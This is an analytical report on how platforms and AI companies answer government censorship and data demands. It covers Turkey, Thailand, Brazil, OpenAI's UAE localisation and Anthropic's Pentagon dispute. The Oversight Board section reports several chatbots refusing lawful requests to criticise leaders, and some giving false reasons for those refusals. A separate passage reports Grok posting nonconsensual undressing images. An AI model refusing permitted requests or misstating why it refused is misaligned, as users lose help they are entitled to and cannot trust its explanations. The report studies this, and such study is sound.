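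India and Thailand are a better pair for examining market size, because the same platforms faced pressure over protests in both countries. *Regulation or Repression?* (Sombatpoonsiri and Mahapatra, 2024) compares the two using documents and a small number of interviews, including six with platform executives in India and two with former platform staff in Thailand. Facebook earned about $209 million from advertising in Thailand in 2020, while its Indian revenue passed $1 billion in 2020–21.

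In 2020 the Thai government ordered Facebook to block Royalist Marketplace, a group with at least a million members that discussed the monarchy. Facebook stalled, then hid the group in Thailand. But its staff had warned the group's administrator, who opened a replacement that attracted two million people. Facebook threatened to close its Thai office if the government acted against the new group. Thai businesses that sold goods through Facebook grew nervous, and the government softened its position.

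A company can have leverage over a state, at least where the market is small and local businesses have no good substitute. In India, by contrast, one platform executive said "the cost of compliance may seem less than the cost of non-compliance". Comparing Thailand with India doesn't isolate the effect of market size, because Thai officials needed a court order to block content and Indian officials often did not.

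In Turkey, large foreign platforms gave in as the penalties rose. A 2020 law required them to appoint a local representative, and Akdeniz and Güven trace their responses in *Digital Obedience Regime* (2026). In November 2020 the regulator fined nine platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, 10 million lira each. None gave in before the regulator imposed a second fine of 30 million lira on 11 December. YouTube agreed to appoint a representative five days later. Facebook and Instagram waited until 18 January, the day before the regulator began banning new advertising on platforms that still refused. Twitter held out under the ban for two months, but gave in shortly before a court could have slowed its traffic.

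The threat to advertising seems to have mattered more than the first fines. But the penalties rose over time, so some companies may just have needed until January to appoint a representative. The law also let companies that complied pay only a quarter of their fines.

Companies facing the same legal threat can respond differently to demands for user data, as Meta and Google later did in Turkey. Since October 2022, Turkish law has allowed courts to slow a platform's traffic by 90 per cent if it withholds data in certain criminal cases. Meta supplied data for 82 per cent of Turkish requests in the second half of 2024. Google refused all 196 requests addressed to its Turkish subsidiary in 2023 and 2024, and by early 2026 Turkey had not slowed any platform under this law.

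Meta's compliance rate had already jumped from 53 to 82 per cent in the first half of 2022, before the law changed, which fits poorly with Akdeniz and Güven's view that the law made Meta more obedient. The rate also rose in India between early 2021 and late 2022, which suggests that Meta may have changed its own procedures. Google complied with some requests too, supplying data in 62 per cent of Turkey's 26 emergency requests in 2023. Still, the gap between the two companies is large enough to suggest that managers had a real choice.

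### Staff within reach

Google refused to keep censoring search in China in 2010 but removed the Navalny app in Russia in 2021. It had employees in both countries, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference. In Russia, agents reportedly threatened a named executive with prison, and no comparable threat in China is known.

The two cases differ in other ways too. Sergey Brin, who had pushed for the refusal in China, no longer helped run the company by 2021. China also required Google to censor a whole service indefinitely, while Russia wanted one app removed for a three-day election.

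Google's behaviour within Russia is better evidence. It complied only after the reported threat, while the app, the law and the market stayed the same. Its refusal to remove the "Noon against Putin" video in 2024 is weaker evidence, because by then it had both fewer staff to protect and little revenue left in Russia.

In Thailand, Facebook's local team feared prosecution under the law against insulting the monarchy, and some worried about relatives in the civil service. Twitter had no office or local staff there in 2021, and one interviewee told Sombatpoonsiri and Mahapatra that it faced less pressure as a result. This supports the idea that officials threaten people they can reach, but it does not show that Twitter refused more orders.

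### Courts and legal recourse

Legal recourse is a realistic chance to challenge an order before a judge who can overturn it. Yahoo had this in the United States but not in China, and it resisted only in the United States. The penalties and the people who handled the demands also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of courts.

A company with access to courts may also choose not to use them. Apple left the lawsuits over ICEBlock and Eyes Up to the apps' developers.

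X's recent lawsuit in India and its dispute with Brazil are useful to compare because Elon Musk owned the company during both. X could obey the Indian orders while challenging them in court, but the Brazilian orders came from the Supreme Court, so X had no higher Brazilian court to appeal to. That may have made open defiance more attractive, though Musk's political views probably mattered too.

### X's defiance in Brazil

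Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered X to block accounts as part of a campaign against disinformation and attacks on democracy. Musk initially vowed not to comply, according to DW's *Brazil allows Musk's X to resume services in country* (2024). He argued that the orders broke Brazilian law. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative, but it kept the service running.

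Closing the office protected X's staff but left X without the representative in Brazil that Moraes required. On 30 August he suspended X throughout the country until it obeyed his orders, paid its fines and appointed one, as PPC Land's *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts 39-day ban on X after compliance* explains. Brazil Reports' *X unblocked in Brazil following payment of fines* (2024) adds that Moraes accused extremist groups of using the platform to spread hate. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Musk's company SpaceX, to cover X's fines. X was therefore still exposed through another of Musk's businesses after its own staff had gone.

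Brazil was X's biggest market in Latin America, according to *Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk's X after platform complies* (Sahmkow, 2024), and Firstpost's *X back in Brazil* (2024) put its active users there at 22 million. By the end of September, X had blocked the accounts and named a representative, according to a court statement reported in Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024).

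X also paid 28.6 million reais, about $5.2 million. The court said the money had gone to the wrong bank, which X denied, according to EFF (2024). Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, after 39 days.

The fines came to about 24 US cents per Brazilian user, so losing the market probably put more pressure on X than the fines did. The case is strong evidence that losing access to a market can lead a company to comply even after a very public refusal.

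The Brazil case is weaker evidence that X had been defending a general principle. The Washington Times (2023) reported that X under Musk had already complied at least partly with 489 of 491 Turkish requests in about six months. In Brazil, supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro thanked Musk with a sign at a rally during the ban. An owner who sympathises with the people a state wants to silence may resist harder for them than for others.

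X was not clearly right to defy the orders, since an independent court had issued them and some of the posts may have been unlawful. But suspending the whole platform is hard to justify under the human rights test, because it cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the disputed accounts.

### Wikipedia's refusal in Turkey

Turkey blocked Wikipedia on 29 April 2017, according to *Access to Wikipedia Reinstated in Turkey*, an account by the site's Turkish lawyers, Gürkaynak, Yıldız and colleagues. The authorities objected to what two articles said about Turkey, one on state-sponsored terrorism and the other on foreign involvement in the Syrian civil war. The Turkish law firm Esin Attorney Partnership explains that the authorities relied on Article 8/A of the country's internet law, which allows urgent blocking for reasons such as national security. Wikipedia encrypts its connections,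 so internet providers cannot see which article someone is reading, and Turkey could not easily block the two articles without blocking the whole site.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that runs Wikipedia, refused Turkey's demands and challenged the country's block on the site. It lost in the lower courts. The foundation then took the case to Turkey's Constitutional Court, along with a non-governmental organisation and two academics, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

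That court ruled on 26 December 2019 that the block violated freedom of expression. The vote was 10 to 6, according to DW's *Turkey lifts ban on Wikipedia* (2020). Bianet's *Access to Wikipedia No Longer Blocked in Turkey After Almost 3 Years* reports that an Ankara judge lifted the block on 15 January 2020, hours after the court published its reasons, and that the site was back that night. Readers in Turkey had been without normal access for two years and eight months.

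Wikipedia could wait out a block because it is funded by donations rather than advertising, so losing readers reduced its revenue very little. Wikimedia also had no local employees for the police to threaten. YouTube, which depends on advertising, once removed videos within hours to regain access to Turkey, according to Reason's *Don't Blame Elon Musk for Turkey's Authoritarian Twitter Censorship*.

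This pair is probably the best evidence that revenue matters, because the state and the penalty were the same in both cases. The comparison is still imperfect because the foundation depends on volunteers to write and edit Wikipedia, and it might have lost them if it had removed their work for a government.

Wikimedia also needed a court willing to rule against the government, and it would have lost if three of the ten judges in the majority had voted the other way. Judges continued to use Article 8/A after that victory, even once the Constitutional Court had found in 2023 that the article itself violated freedom of expression.

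After Turkey arrested Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, in March 2025, Turkish courts ordered blocks on more than 700 X accounts, Akdeniz and Güven report. X hid hundreds of them in Turkey, including the mayor's, which had 9.7 million followers.

### What larger studies find

Ten cases are too few to show what usually happens, so some researchers have used companies' transparency reports. Yu, Shen and Chen (2019), in *Governance on Social Media Data*, studied how often Facebook supplied user data to 105 governments in 2017. They used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding the others constant.

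Facebook replied more often to freer countries, with a reply rate about 14 percentage points higher for each extra point on a ten-point freedom index. It also replied more often to less stable countries, with a rate about 15 percentage points higher for each point lower on a stability scale from −2.5 to 2.5. National income, the rule of law and Americans' opinion of the country had no statistically significant effect.

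These results do not test leverage directly. The researchers considered including Facebook's market share but had figures for only 41 of the countries. Freedom and the rule of law also tend to go together, so their effects are hard to separate in a sample of this size. The study covers a single year, so it cannot show whether Facebook's answers changed when conditions in a country changed.

The evidence on content removal is less clear. Twitter complied with almost the same share of removal requests from autocracies (38.5 per cent) as from democracies (38.7 per cent), according to *Democracy and Internet Control* (Meher and Zhang, 2023), which examined 272,597 requests from 91 countries. Sergei Pashakhin studied transparency reports from Google, Meta and Twitter for 2013 to 2022 and found that the companies complied less in countries that were becoming more autocratic. Compliance was generally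 below 50 per cent everywhere, according to *What Transparency Reports Can Tell Us about Platform Engagement* (Bruns, 2024), a summary of Pashakhin's conference talk.

The studies count different things and classify countries differently, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. They do weaken the idea that companies obey autocracies most because autocracies can threaten them more. But equal compliance rates would not prove that companies treat autocracies and democracies equally. If a careful lawyer would reject a larger share of the autocracies' requests, a company that obeys the same share from both is being more lenient towards the autocracies.

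### Why compliance rates mislead

A low compliance rate can reflect poor paperwork rather than resistance. One platform answered only about 21 per cent of Azerbaijan's emergency requests for data in one year, and CyberHub-AM's *Armenia–Azerbaijan* attributes the refusals to missing documents and justification. Refusing a forged order is also not resistance to a state, and Google has received forged court orders, including five that private individuals made to look like German court orders, according to Google's *What is a content removal request?*.

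Companies also differ in whether they count requests or the items those requests cover, and one request may name a single post or thousands. In the first half of 2021 Turkey sent TikTok 113 requests covering 270 items, and two years later it sent 107 requests covering 3,958. Counting only requests would show a slight fall, although the number of items grew almost fifteenfold. Platforma reports a far larger gap at Google, where 355 Russian requests covered about 1.4 million links in search results.

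A high removal rate does not always mean that Google did what a government asked. *Transparency Data*, by Maynard, who helped write Google's transparency reports on Greater China for ten years, calculates removal rates from the company's figures. It counts content as removed if Google took it down for legal reasons or under its own policies, or if it had already disappeared.

Two reports by the same company can give very different impressions. LinkedIn's Turkish report for the second half of 2022 listed no requests, but its global report showed ten from the Turkish government, nine of which LinkedIn carried out. Akdeniz and Güven suspect that LinkedIn hides the true scale. The explanation may be more innocent, since the Turkish report covered only complaints about personal rights and privacy, but someone who read only that report would still be misled.

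Outsiders can rarely check the figures in companies' transparency reports, as *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) points out, and governments sometimes make this harder. *Better Transparency Reporting Can Shed Light on Russian Internet Censorship* (Hovyadinov, 2020) found that, at Russia's request, Google did not publish demands to remove tens of thousands of search links. Hovyadinov, a former Google lawyer, also warns that labels such as "national security" can make requests to remove calls for protest look legitimate.

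Transparency reports leave out most informal pressure, as Apple's did with ICEBlock. In Vietnam, the government pressed local companies to stop advertising on social media. Two months later, Facebook promised officials a separate channel to prioritize their requests, according to Verdict. The statistics may include requests sent through such a channel, but they omit the threat to advertising that made Facebook more cooperative.

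Finally, compliance rates depend on what governments choose to ask for. Suppose officials send a company 80 requests about fraud and 20 about their critics, and the company carries out only the first 80, a compliance rate of 80 per cent. If officials then stop sending the requests they expect it to refuse, the rate rises to 100 per cent even though the company's policy hasn't changed. The Thai government's retreat after Facebook threatened to close its office shows how this could happen.

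Some statistical evidence also suggests that governments adjust their requests. Meher and Zhang found that democratic governments sent fewer takedown requests as elections approached, probably because they feared looking like censors, but found no such change in autocracies. The finding concerns how voters react rather than how companies respond, but it shows that officials do not ask companies to remove everything they would like removed.

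X's compliance rate of 91.49 per cent in India is hard to compare with Twitter's global rate of 38.6 per cent. X may have become more compliant, but India may also have sent it different requests, and officials may have learned which ones it would accept.

### Why famous refusals are a poor sample

Companies have good reason to publicise a refusal and keep quiet when they obey. Apple published a letter to its customers when it fought the FBI, while Yahoo's role in the Shi Tao case became public only because a Chinese court mentioned it in a verdict. Someone who knew only the famous disputes would probably overestimate how often companies resist.

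Secrecy can also hide resistance, as it did for years when Yahoo fought the American government. So we can't be certain which way the bias runs in every country, but thousands of routine orders are handled almost automatically, which suggests that quiet compliance is much more common.

Disputes that reach court are also unusual because a company has little reason to fight a clearly lawful order, and a government may drop one it expects to lose. The cases that remain tend to be uncertain or unusually important to one side. Wikipedia's victory is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a typical website that refused a Turkish order. By the end of 2024, Turkey had blocked 1,264,506 websites and domain names, according to Akdeniz and Güven. Many were probably ordinary illegal sites, but Turkey also blocked the chat platform Discord and the games platform Roblox that year.

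Sampling government orders and then looking at how companies answered them would be fairer. This was once partly possible for Twitter, which automatically sent copies of removal requests to Lumen, a public database. Twitter's last recorded submission was on 14 April 2023, according to a Washington Times report about two weeks later.

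## How AI companies have answered censorship demands from foreign governments

Transparency reports show, imperfectly, how platforms treat government orders, but there is little comparable information about chatbots. Governments' requests to change what an AI model tells people rarely become public, so the evidence comes mainly from a few disputes, AI companies' policies and tests of their models.

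### What a demand on a chatbot looks like

A platform can delete a post, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so deleting one answer doesn't prevent the next. A government that dislikes what a chatbot tells people can block the service, make the company filter its answers, ask for a version of the model adapted to the country, or complain.

Governments can block an AI service without the company's help, and Russia, Turkey and China already block some. A block also stops people from using the chatbot for schoolwork or cover letters, much as Turkey blocked all of Wikipedia because of two articles.

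Filtering software checks questions or answers for forbidden subjects before the user sees a reply. A company can switch it on in one country only, as with geo-blocking. But the software has to classify sentences that nobody has written before, so it will sometimes block a harmless answer and let a forbidden one through. Albergotti (2026) points out in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that AI models are somewhat unpredictable and that users can find ways around their restrictions.

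Censorship is harder to notice when the company adapts the model itself than when it deletes a post, because the person who wrote the post may well find out and protest. If a user asks an adapted chatbot about a strike, it might give a fluent, polite answer that leaves out why the workers walked out, and the user would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

An informal complaint could have the widest effect, because a company might change its model in every country to calm an angry minister.

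Governments can also ask AI companies to identify a chatbot's users. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes a discussion that the Global Network Initiative held with members and outside experts, which covered "reverse" searches, in which investigators start with a prompt and ask the company who typed it. In an American child safety case, a suspect had shared his ChatGPT prompts with an undercover agent in an anonymous chat, and the government used them to identify him. Abdalla considers that request properly limited but warns that governments could misuse the technique. A security service could ask for everyone who had requested help with a protest leaflet, which would be worse than the request about Shi Tao because it would not start from a suspect. As with Yahoo, what the company can hand over depends largely on what it has chosen to store and whether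 it can link a conversation to a person.

### India's complaint about Gemini

In February 2024 a user in India asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way, but was more guarded when asked the same thing about Donald Trump. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's junior technology minister, wrote on X that the answer broke the country's technology rules and criminal law.

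Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem, which it did not dispute, and that Gemini was not always reliable on politics and current events. Chandrasekhar later said the company had apologised.

On 1 March the technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to people in India. Start-up founders and investors protested, and two weeks later the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept the advice to label unreliable models.

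Also in March, Google said it was restricting the election questions that Gemini would answer in India, where a general election was weeks away. The minister's complaint probably made Google keener to stay out of Indian politics, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Google had announced similar limits for the American election the previous December.

The complaint about Modi is hard to justify under the human rights test, because Gemini had reported an opinion about a head of government. Chandrasekhar had a better point about inconsistency, since a chatbot that answers directly about one leader and evasively about another can mislead people. But Google could have fixed that by making Gemini answer equally directly about both. Platform users in India had some chance of learning that the government had ordered a post removed, whereas Gemini's users could see only that it had begun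 to answer less.

### Grok in Turkey and India

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also posts public replies on X. In early July 2025, after an update, it began to produce vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Turkey's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, when Turkish users prompted it. On 9 July a court in Ankara ordered about 50 of its posts blocked, and prosecutors opened an investigation. The order was Turkey's first ban on content from an AI tool.

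Although Grok is a chatbot, the court mostly treated it like any other account on X. X could hide the listed posts in Turkey without changing the model. A government minister said Turkey could ban Grok altogether if necessary, but Grok remained available.

It is hard to tell how much xAI did to satisfy Turkey. The same update had led Grok to praise Hitler in English, and the company was already deleting posts and rewriting Grok's instructions because of the international outcry. Turkey's order was also only partly political. Some of the posts were crude abuse that few people would defend as political argument, but the Turkish law that makes insulting the president a crime fails the human rights test.

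India's action against Grok in January 2026 had a much stronger justification. Users asked Grok to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. On 2 January the technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about this and warned that the company could lose its safe harbour. According to Indian officials, X admitted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over similar images.

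In mid-January X said it would stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. X was thus geo-blocking a capability of its product as well as particular images.

Sexual images of a real person made without her consent violate her privacy and harm her reputation, both of which a state may protect under the human rights test. X's cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond if India told it to make Grok's answers more favorable to Modi. Counting the two kinds of demand together could make a company that readily removes abusive images seem obedient to political censors.

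### OpenAI's localisation policy

The officials in these disputes complained after a chatbot had said something, but OpenAI has also planned for governments that want an adapted model from the start. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, offering governments help with data centres and a customised ChatGPT for their citizens (OpenAI, 2025). It promised to spread "democratic AI" as an alternative to authoritarian versions. The first partner, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, was the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy that bans political parties and punishes criticism of its rulers.

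OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026, says a localised ChatGPT may use local languages and accents, follow local laws and reflect a country's culture. A pilot version for students in Estonia incorporates the national curriculum.

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, includes red-line principles that apply to every deployment. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or to be used for manipulation or to erode civic participation.

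OpenAI makes further promises about the products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may affect tone, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, and it must also identify anything added. These notices are better than the general statement on google.cn because users would know which answers to distrust.

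However, the promises to disclose omissions and to preserve the balance of facts are hard to keep together. Suppose a law bans criticism of a king and a user asks whether he has been a good ruler. If ChatGPT omits every criticism and says so, it has kept the first promise but has surely changed the balance of facts. OpenAI seems to let ChatGPT leave material out if it tells the user, but not slant an answer secretly. That distinction is sensible, though the user still doesn't get the criticism.

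The larger gap is that OpenAI's commitments on balance and notices cover its own consumer products, so they do not clearly protect people who use a version it supplies to a government.

### What OpenAI supplied to the UAE

On the day OpenAI published the policy, Albergotti reported that the company was working on such a version with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. People familiar with the project said the model would suit the country's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

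OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the version was for the UAE government's own use and that the global ChatGPT would remain available in the country. The government version would follow Emirati law on prohibited content and notify users when a restriction applied. OpenAI would give an existing model additional training, because training a new one from scratch would cost too much.

Under OpenAI's policy, someone in Dubai who asks ordinary ChatGPT about a jailed dissident should get either a balanced answer or a notice that the law prevents one. A civil servant who asks the government's version the same question might get neither. This is less worrying if only officials use the government's version, since a government may tell its own staff its position, but it would matter much more if the government offered the same model to schools or the public.

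The UAE also has unusual leverage over OpenAI. MGX, an Emirati investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and OpenAI was seeking another $50 billion in early 2026. G42 is also a partner in a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi. Russia and India could threaten a platform's staff or its access to users, but neither was a source of capital for the platform.

The work OpenAI has publicly delivered so far sounds much less political. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes agreements signed on 2 November. In one project, OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against the emirate's rules, starting with food imports. The officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to a rule. Under another agreement, AI will be used to analyse investments for Mubadala,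 Abu Dhabi's sovereign investor. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that the partnership with the emirate's government began early in the year.

Abu Dhabi's civil servants mostly use Microsoft's Copilot for everyday work. In July the Abu Dhabi Government (2026) made Copilot its standard AI tool and said 35,000 employees would have it.

It is unclear whether the version with the monarchy's political line was ever finished. The UAE may have dropped the idea, or its officials may be using such a model without having announced it. The projects in Abu Dhabi do not show which is true, because they mainly belong to one emirate, while Albergotti's sources described a model for the national government.

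The agreement most likely to test OpenAI's policy is a five-year deal with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools across the UAE. OpenAI's promises about balance and notices may not cover pupils who use a product that Inception42 runs. OpenAI could close this gap by extending both promises to any version that a government or its partners offer to the public.

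OpenAI might also face new demands if it runs the models locally. The permit project uses data centres inside the UAE. *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*, from Middle East AI News, describes a similar service for businesses there. Customers like having their data processed in their own country, but local police can also reach it more easily there, as they could with Yahoo's records in Beijing.

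### Why American companies do not offer their chatbots in China

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude mainland China from their supported regions, and Google does not offer Gemini there. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China from connecting to its models. Anthropic went further in September 2025 by refusing to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services.

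China would not allow these chatbots in as they are. Developers must embed "core socialist values", obtain a licence and, before launching, file a security self-assessment with the internet regulator, according to the Global Network Initiative's *"Hard" Governance in AI Deployment*. For example, under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, developers keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. They keep another 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those.

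A company therefore cannot meet the standard by having its chatbot refuse all political questions. The chatbot has to give acceptable answers about China's political system, which is more than google.cn did by leaving out links.

The absence of American chatbots from China does not show that the companies refused to censor. They also worry about national security and about Chinese rivals copying their models, and China blocks the services anyway. In 2010, Google gave up a censored service it was already running in China. OpenAI and Anthropic have never had a Chinese consumer business to give up, so they lose much less by staying out, and their absence is weaker evidence of their principles.

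For a similar reason, Russia provides even less evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially serve the country, so Roskomnadzor has little to ask of them. Russian users of ChatGPT generally reach it through VPNs or intermediaries.

Apple can't easily avoid China's censorship demands on AI, because it sells iPhones there and advertises AI as one of their features. Outside China, iPhones can pass some questions to ChatGPT. For China, Apple partnered with Alibaba, whose chairman confirmed the arrangement in February 2025. According to press reports that year, Apple planned to run its own models on the phone and have Alibaba software filter their answers to meet official requirements. The features still needed approval from the Chinese regulator.

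If the reports are right, Apple would leave much of the daily censorship to a company that Chinese officials can instruct directly. Yahoo similarly distanced itself from the Chinese police when it handed its business in China to Alibaba in 2005. This arrangement may spare Apple's engineers some unpleasant decisions, but iPhone users in China would get the same censored answers as if Apple did the censoring itself.

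### The Oversight Board's tests

Because AI companies disclose so little, the Oversight Board tested their models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, it put questions to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board is a group of experts that rules on disputed content on Facebook and Instagram, and its funding comes from a trust that Meta set up.

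The study covered five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, it used four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general.

Two of the seven prompts asked for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick criticizing the target. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target was doing a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. Of the last two, one asked the model to justify violence against the target and the other asked for a satirical poem about it. The researchers repeated every combination five times and collected 13,524 responses. They counted a flattering flyer or an evasive answer as a refusal.

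On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests to criticise the authorities in the restrictive places, compared with 14 per cent in the permissive ones. The models differed widely from one another.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
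| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

The other two models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4 often refused requests about nearly every country, including almost half of those about Chile, Japan, Britain and the United States.

Some of the rates for individual models may be wrong. The text of the Board's study says Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests about Taiwan, but a separate table shows it refusing a quarter of them. If the table's labels for the Gemini and DeepSeek models were mixed up, that would explain the mismatch for those models, but the figures for GPT-5.2 also differ. This does not affect the averages.

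For the other prompts, the restrictive laws made no significant difference to how often the models refused. They declined 41 per cent of requests for an opinion in both groups, and more than 90 per cent of requests about violence.

The researchers sent all their questions in English from an Australian internet address and used the models directly, without the companies' apps or the cloud providers' additional filters. The results show that a person in Australia may find it harder to get help criticising the Thai king than the British one, although criticising either is legal there. They do not show what a user in Bangkok would see.

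### Why a refusal need not come from a government

The study cannot say why the models refused. A government demand is one possible cause, but several of the results fit other explanations better.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer requested, while Gemini 3 Pro refused all five requests for a flyer about Cambodia's king. If a government had pressed Google to protect certain leaders, both models would probably have refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five flyers about Xi Jinping, although Anthropic has no service in China for Beijing to threaten. It also refused almost half of the requests to criticise Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5 per cent of such requests about the other permissive places. Taiwan does not punish this kind of criticism, so the model cannot have been following a Taiwanese law.

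Training data could produce the pattern without anyone intending it. News articles about the Thai monarchy often mention people going to prison for insulting it, so a model may learn to connect the subject with danger. Companies then train their models to avoid putting people at risk, which could lead the models to refuse requests about the monarchy. The Board's results on opinions support this. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive places, 57 per cent of their explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12 per cent for the permissive places.

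The models' own explanations are poor evidence of why they refused. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, but a model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its refusal. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes claimed that it never made protest material about any political leader, yet it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump.

State influence is most likely in DeepSeek's case. The company has to follow Chinese rules on what its models say, and DeepSeek-V3 responded favourably to all 60 opinion questions about China's authorities that it answered. Even here, the test cannot separate the effect of those rules from the effect of Chinese training data.

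An accidental refusal can obstruct a user as much as a deliberate one. It may also suit a censor better than an order would, because the government has asked for nothing and the company has made no decision that anyone can challenge. Companies could reduce the problem by testing whether their models treat leaders alike, and the results for Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast suggest that equal treatment is achievable. The Board also wants companies to publish how they respond to government demands and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer.

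### What the companies' usage policies say

Most AI companies publish rules on what customers may do with their models. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* quotes Anthropic's ban on helping censors, which is the most explicit. Customers may not use its models to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization", so a ministry may not use Claude to pick out posts for deletion.

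OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do not mention censorship by name. They forbid customers to use its services to interfere with other people's "exercise of human rights", which could cover a ministry that censors if OpenAI chose to read it that way. In separate principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI says it prioritises governments that share its values, but accepts that some American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". The principles also rule out using AI to retaliate against people for the "lawful exercise of rights". The word "lawful" could weaken that protection in a country where criticising the ruler is a crime.

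Rules that require users to obey the law raise a similar difficulty. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users to "violate applicable law or regulations". This makes sense for fraud or child abuse, but read literally, it also forbids a Thai user to ask Gemini for a joke about the king.

These policies restrict customers but do not cover what the company itself will do if a government orders it to change its model's answers, the demand most like those made on Google and Twitter. A company can also make exceptions to its own rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows it to tailor the restrictions for some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. When Anthropic described an exception for foreign intelligence analysis, it said the ban on censorship would still apply.

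## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms and the government's response

In February 2026 Anthropic refused terms that would have let the US military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal and military business. The dispute was over permitted uses, not censorship, because nobody ordered Anthropic to remove content or change Claude's answers. It still publicly tested whether an AI company would keep its policy under pressure from its own government.

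### The demand for all lawful uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history, most of it undisputed, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military customers was looser than its public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

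The two bans existed only in contracts. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans. Officials had not treated the bans as a security problem. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

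That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told officials to put similar language into every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have been compelled assistance. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

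Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

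The formal designation, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower and covered military procurement. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that the government should control a weapon of war because voters can remove a president and courts and Congress can restrain the military, while Anthropic is an unelected company. A commander who relies on Claude needs to know that it will work in any lawful operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, who backed the Pentagon in court, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical tool.

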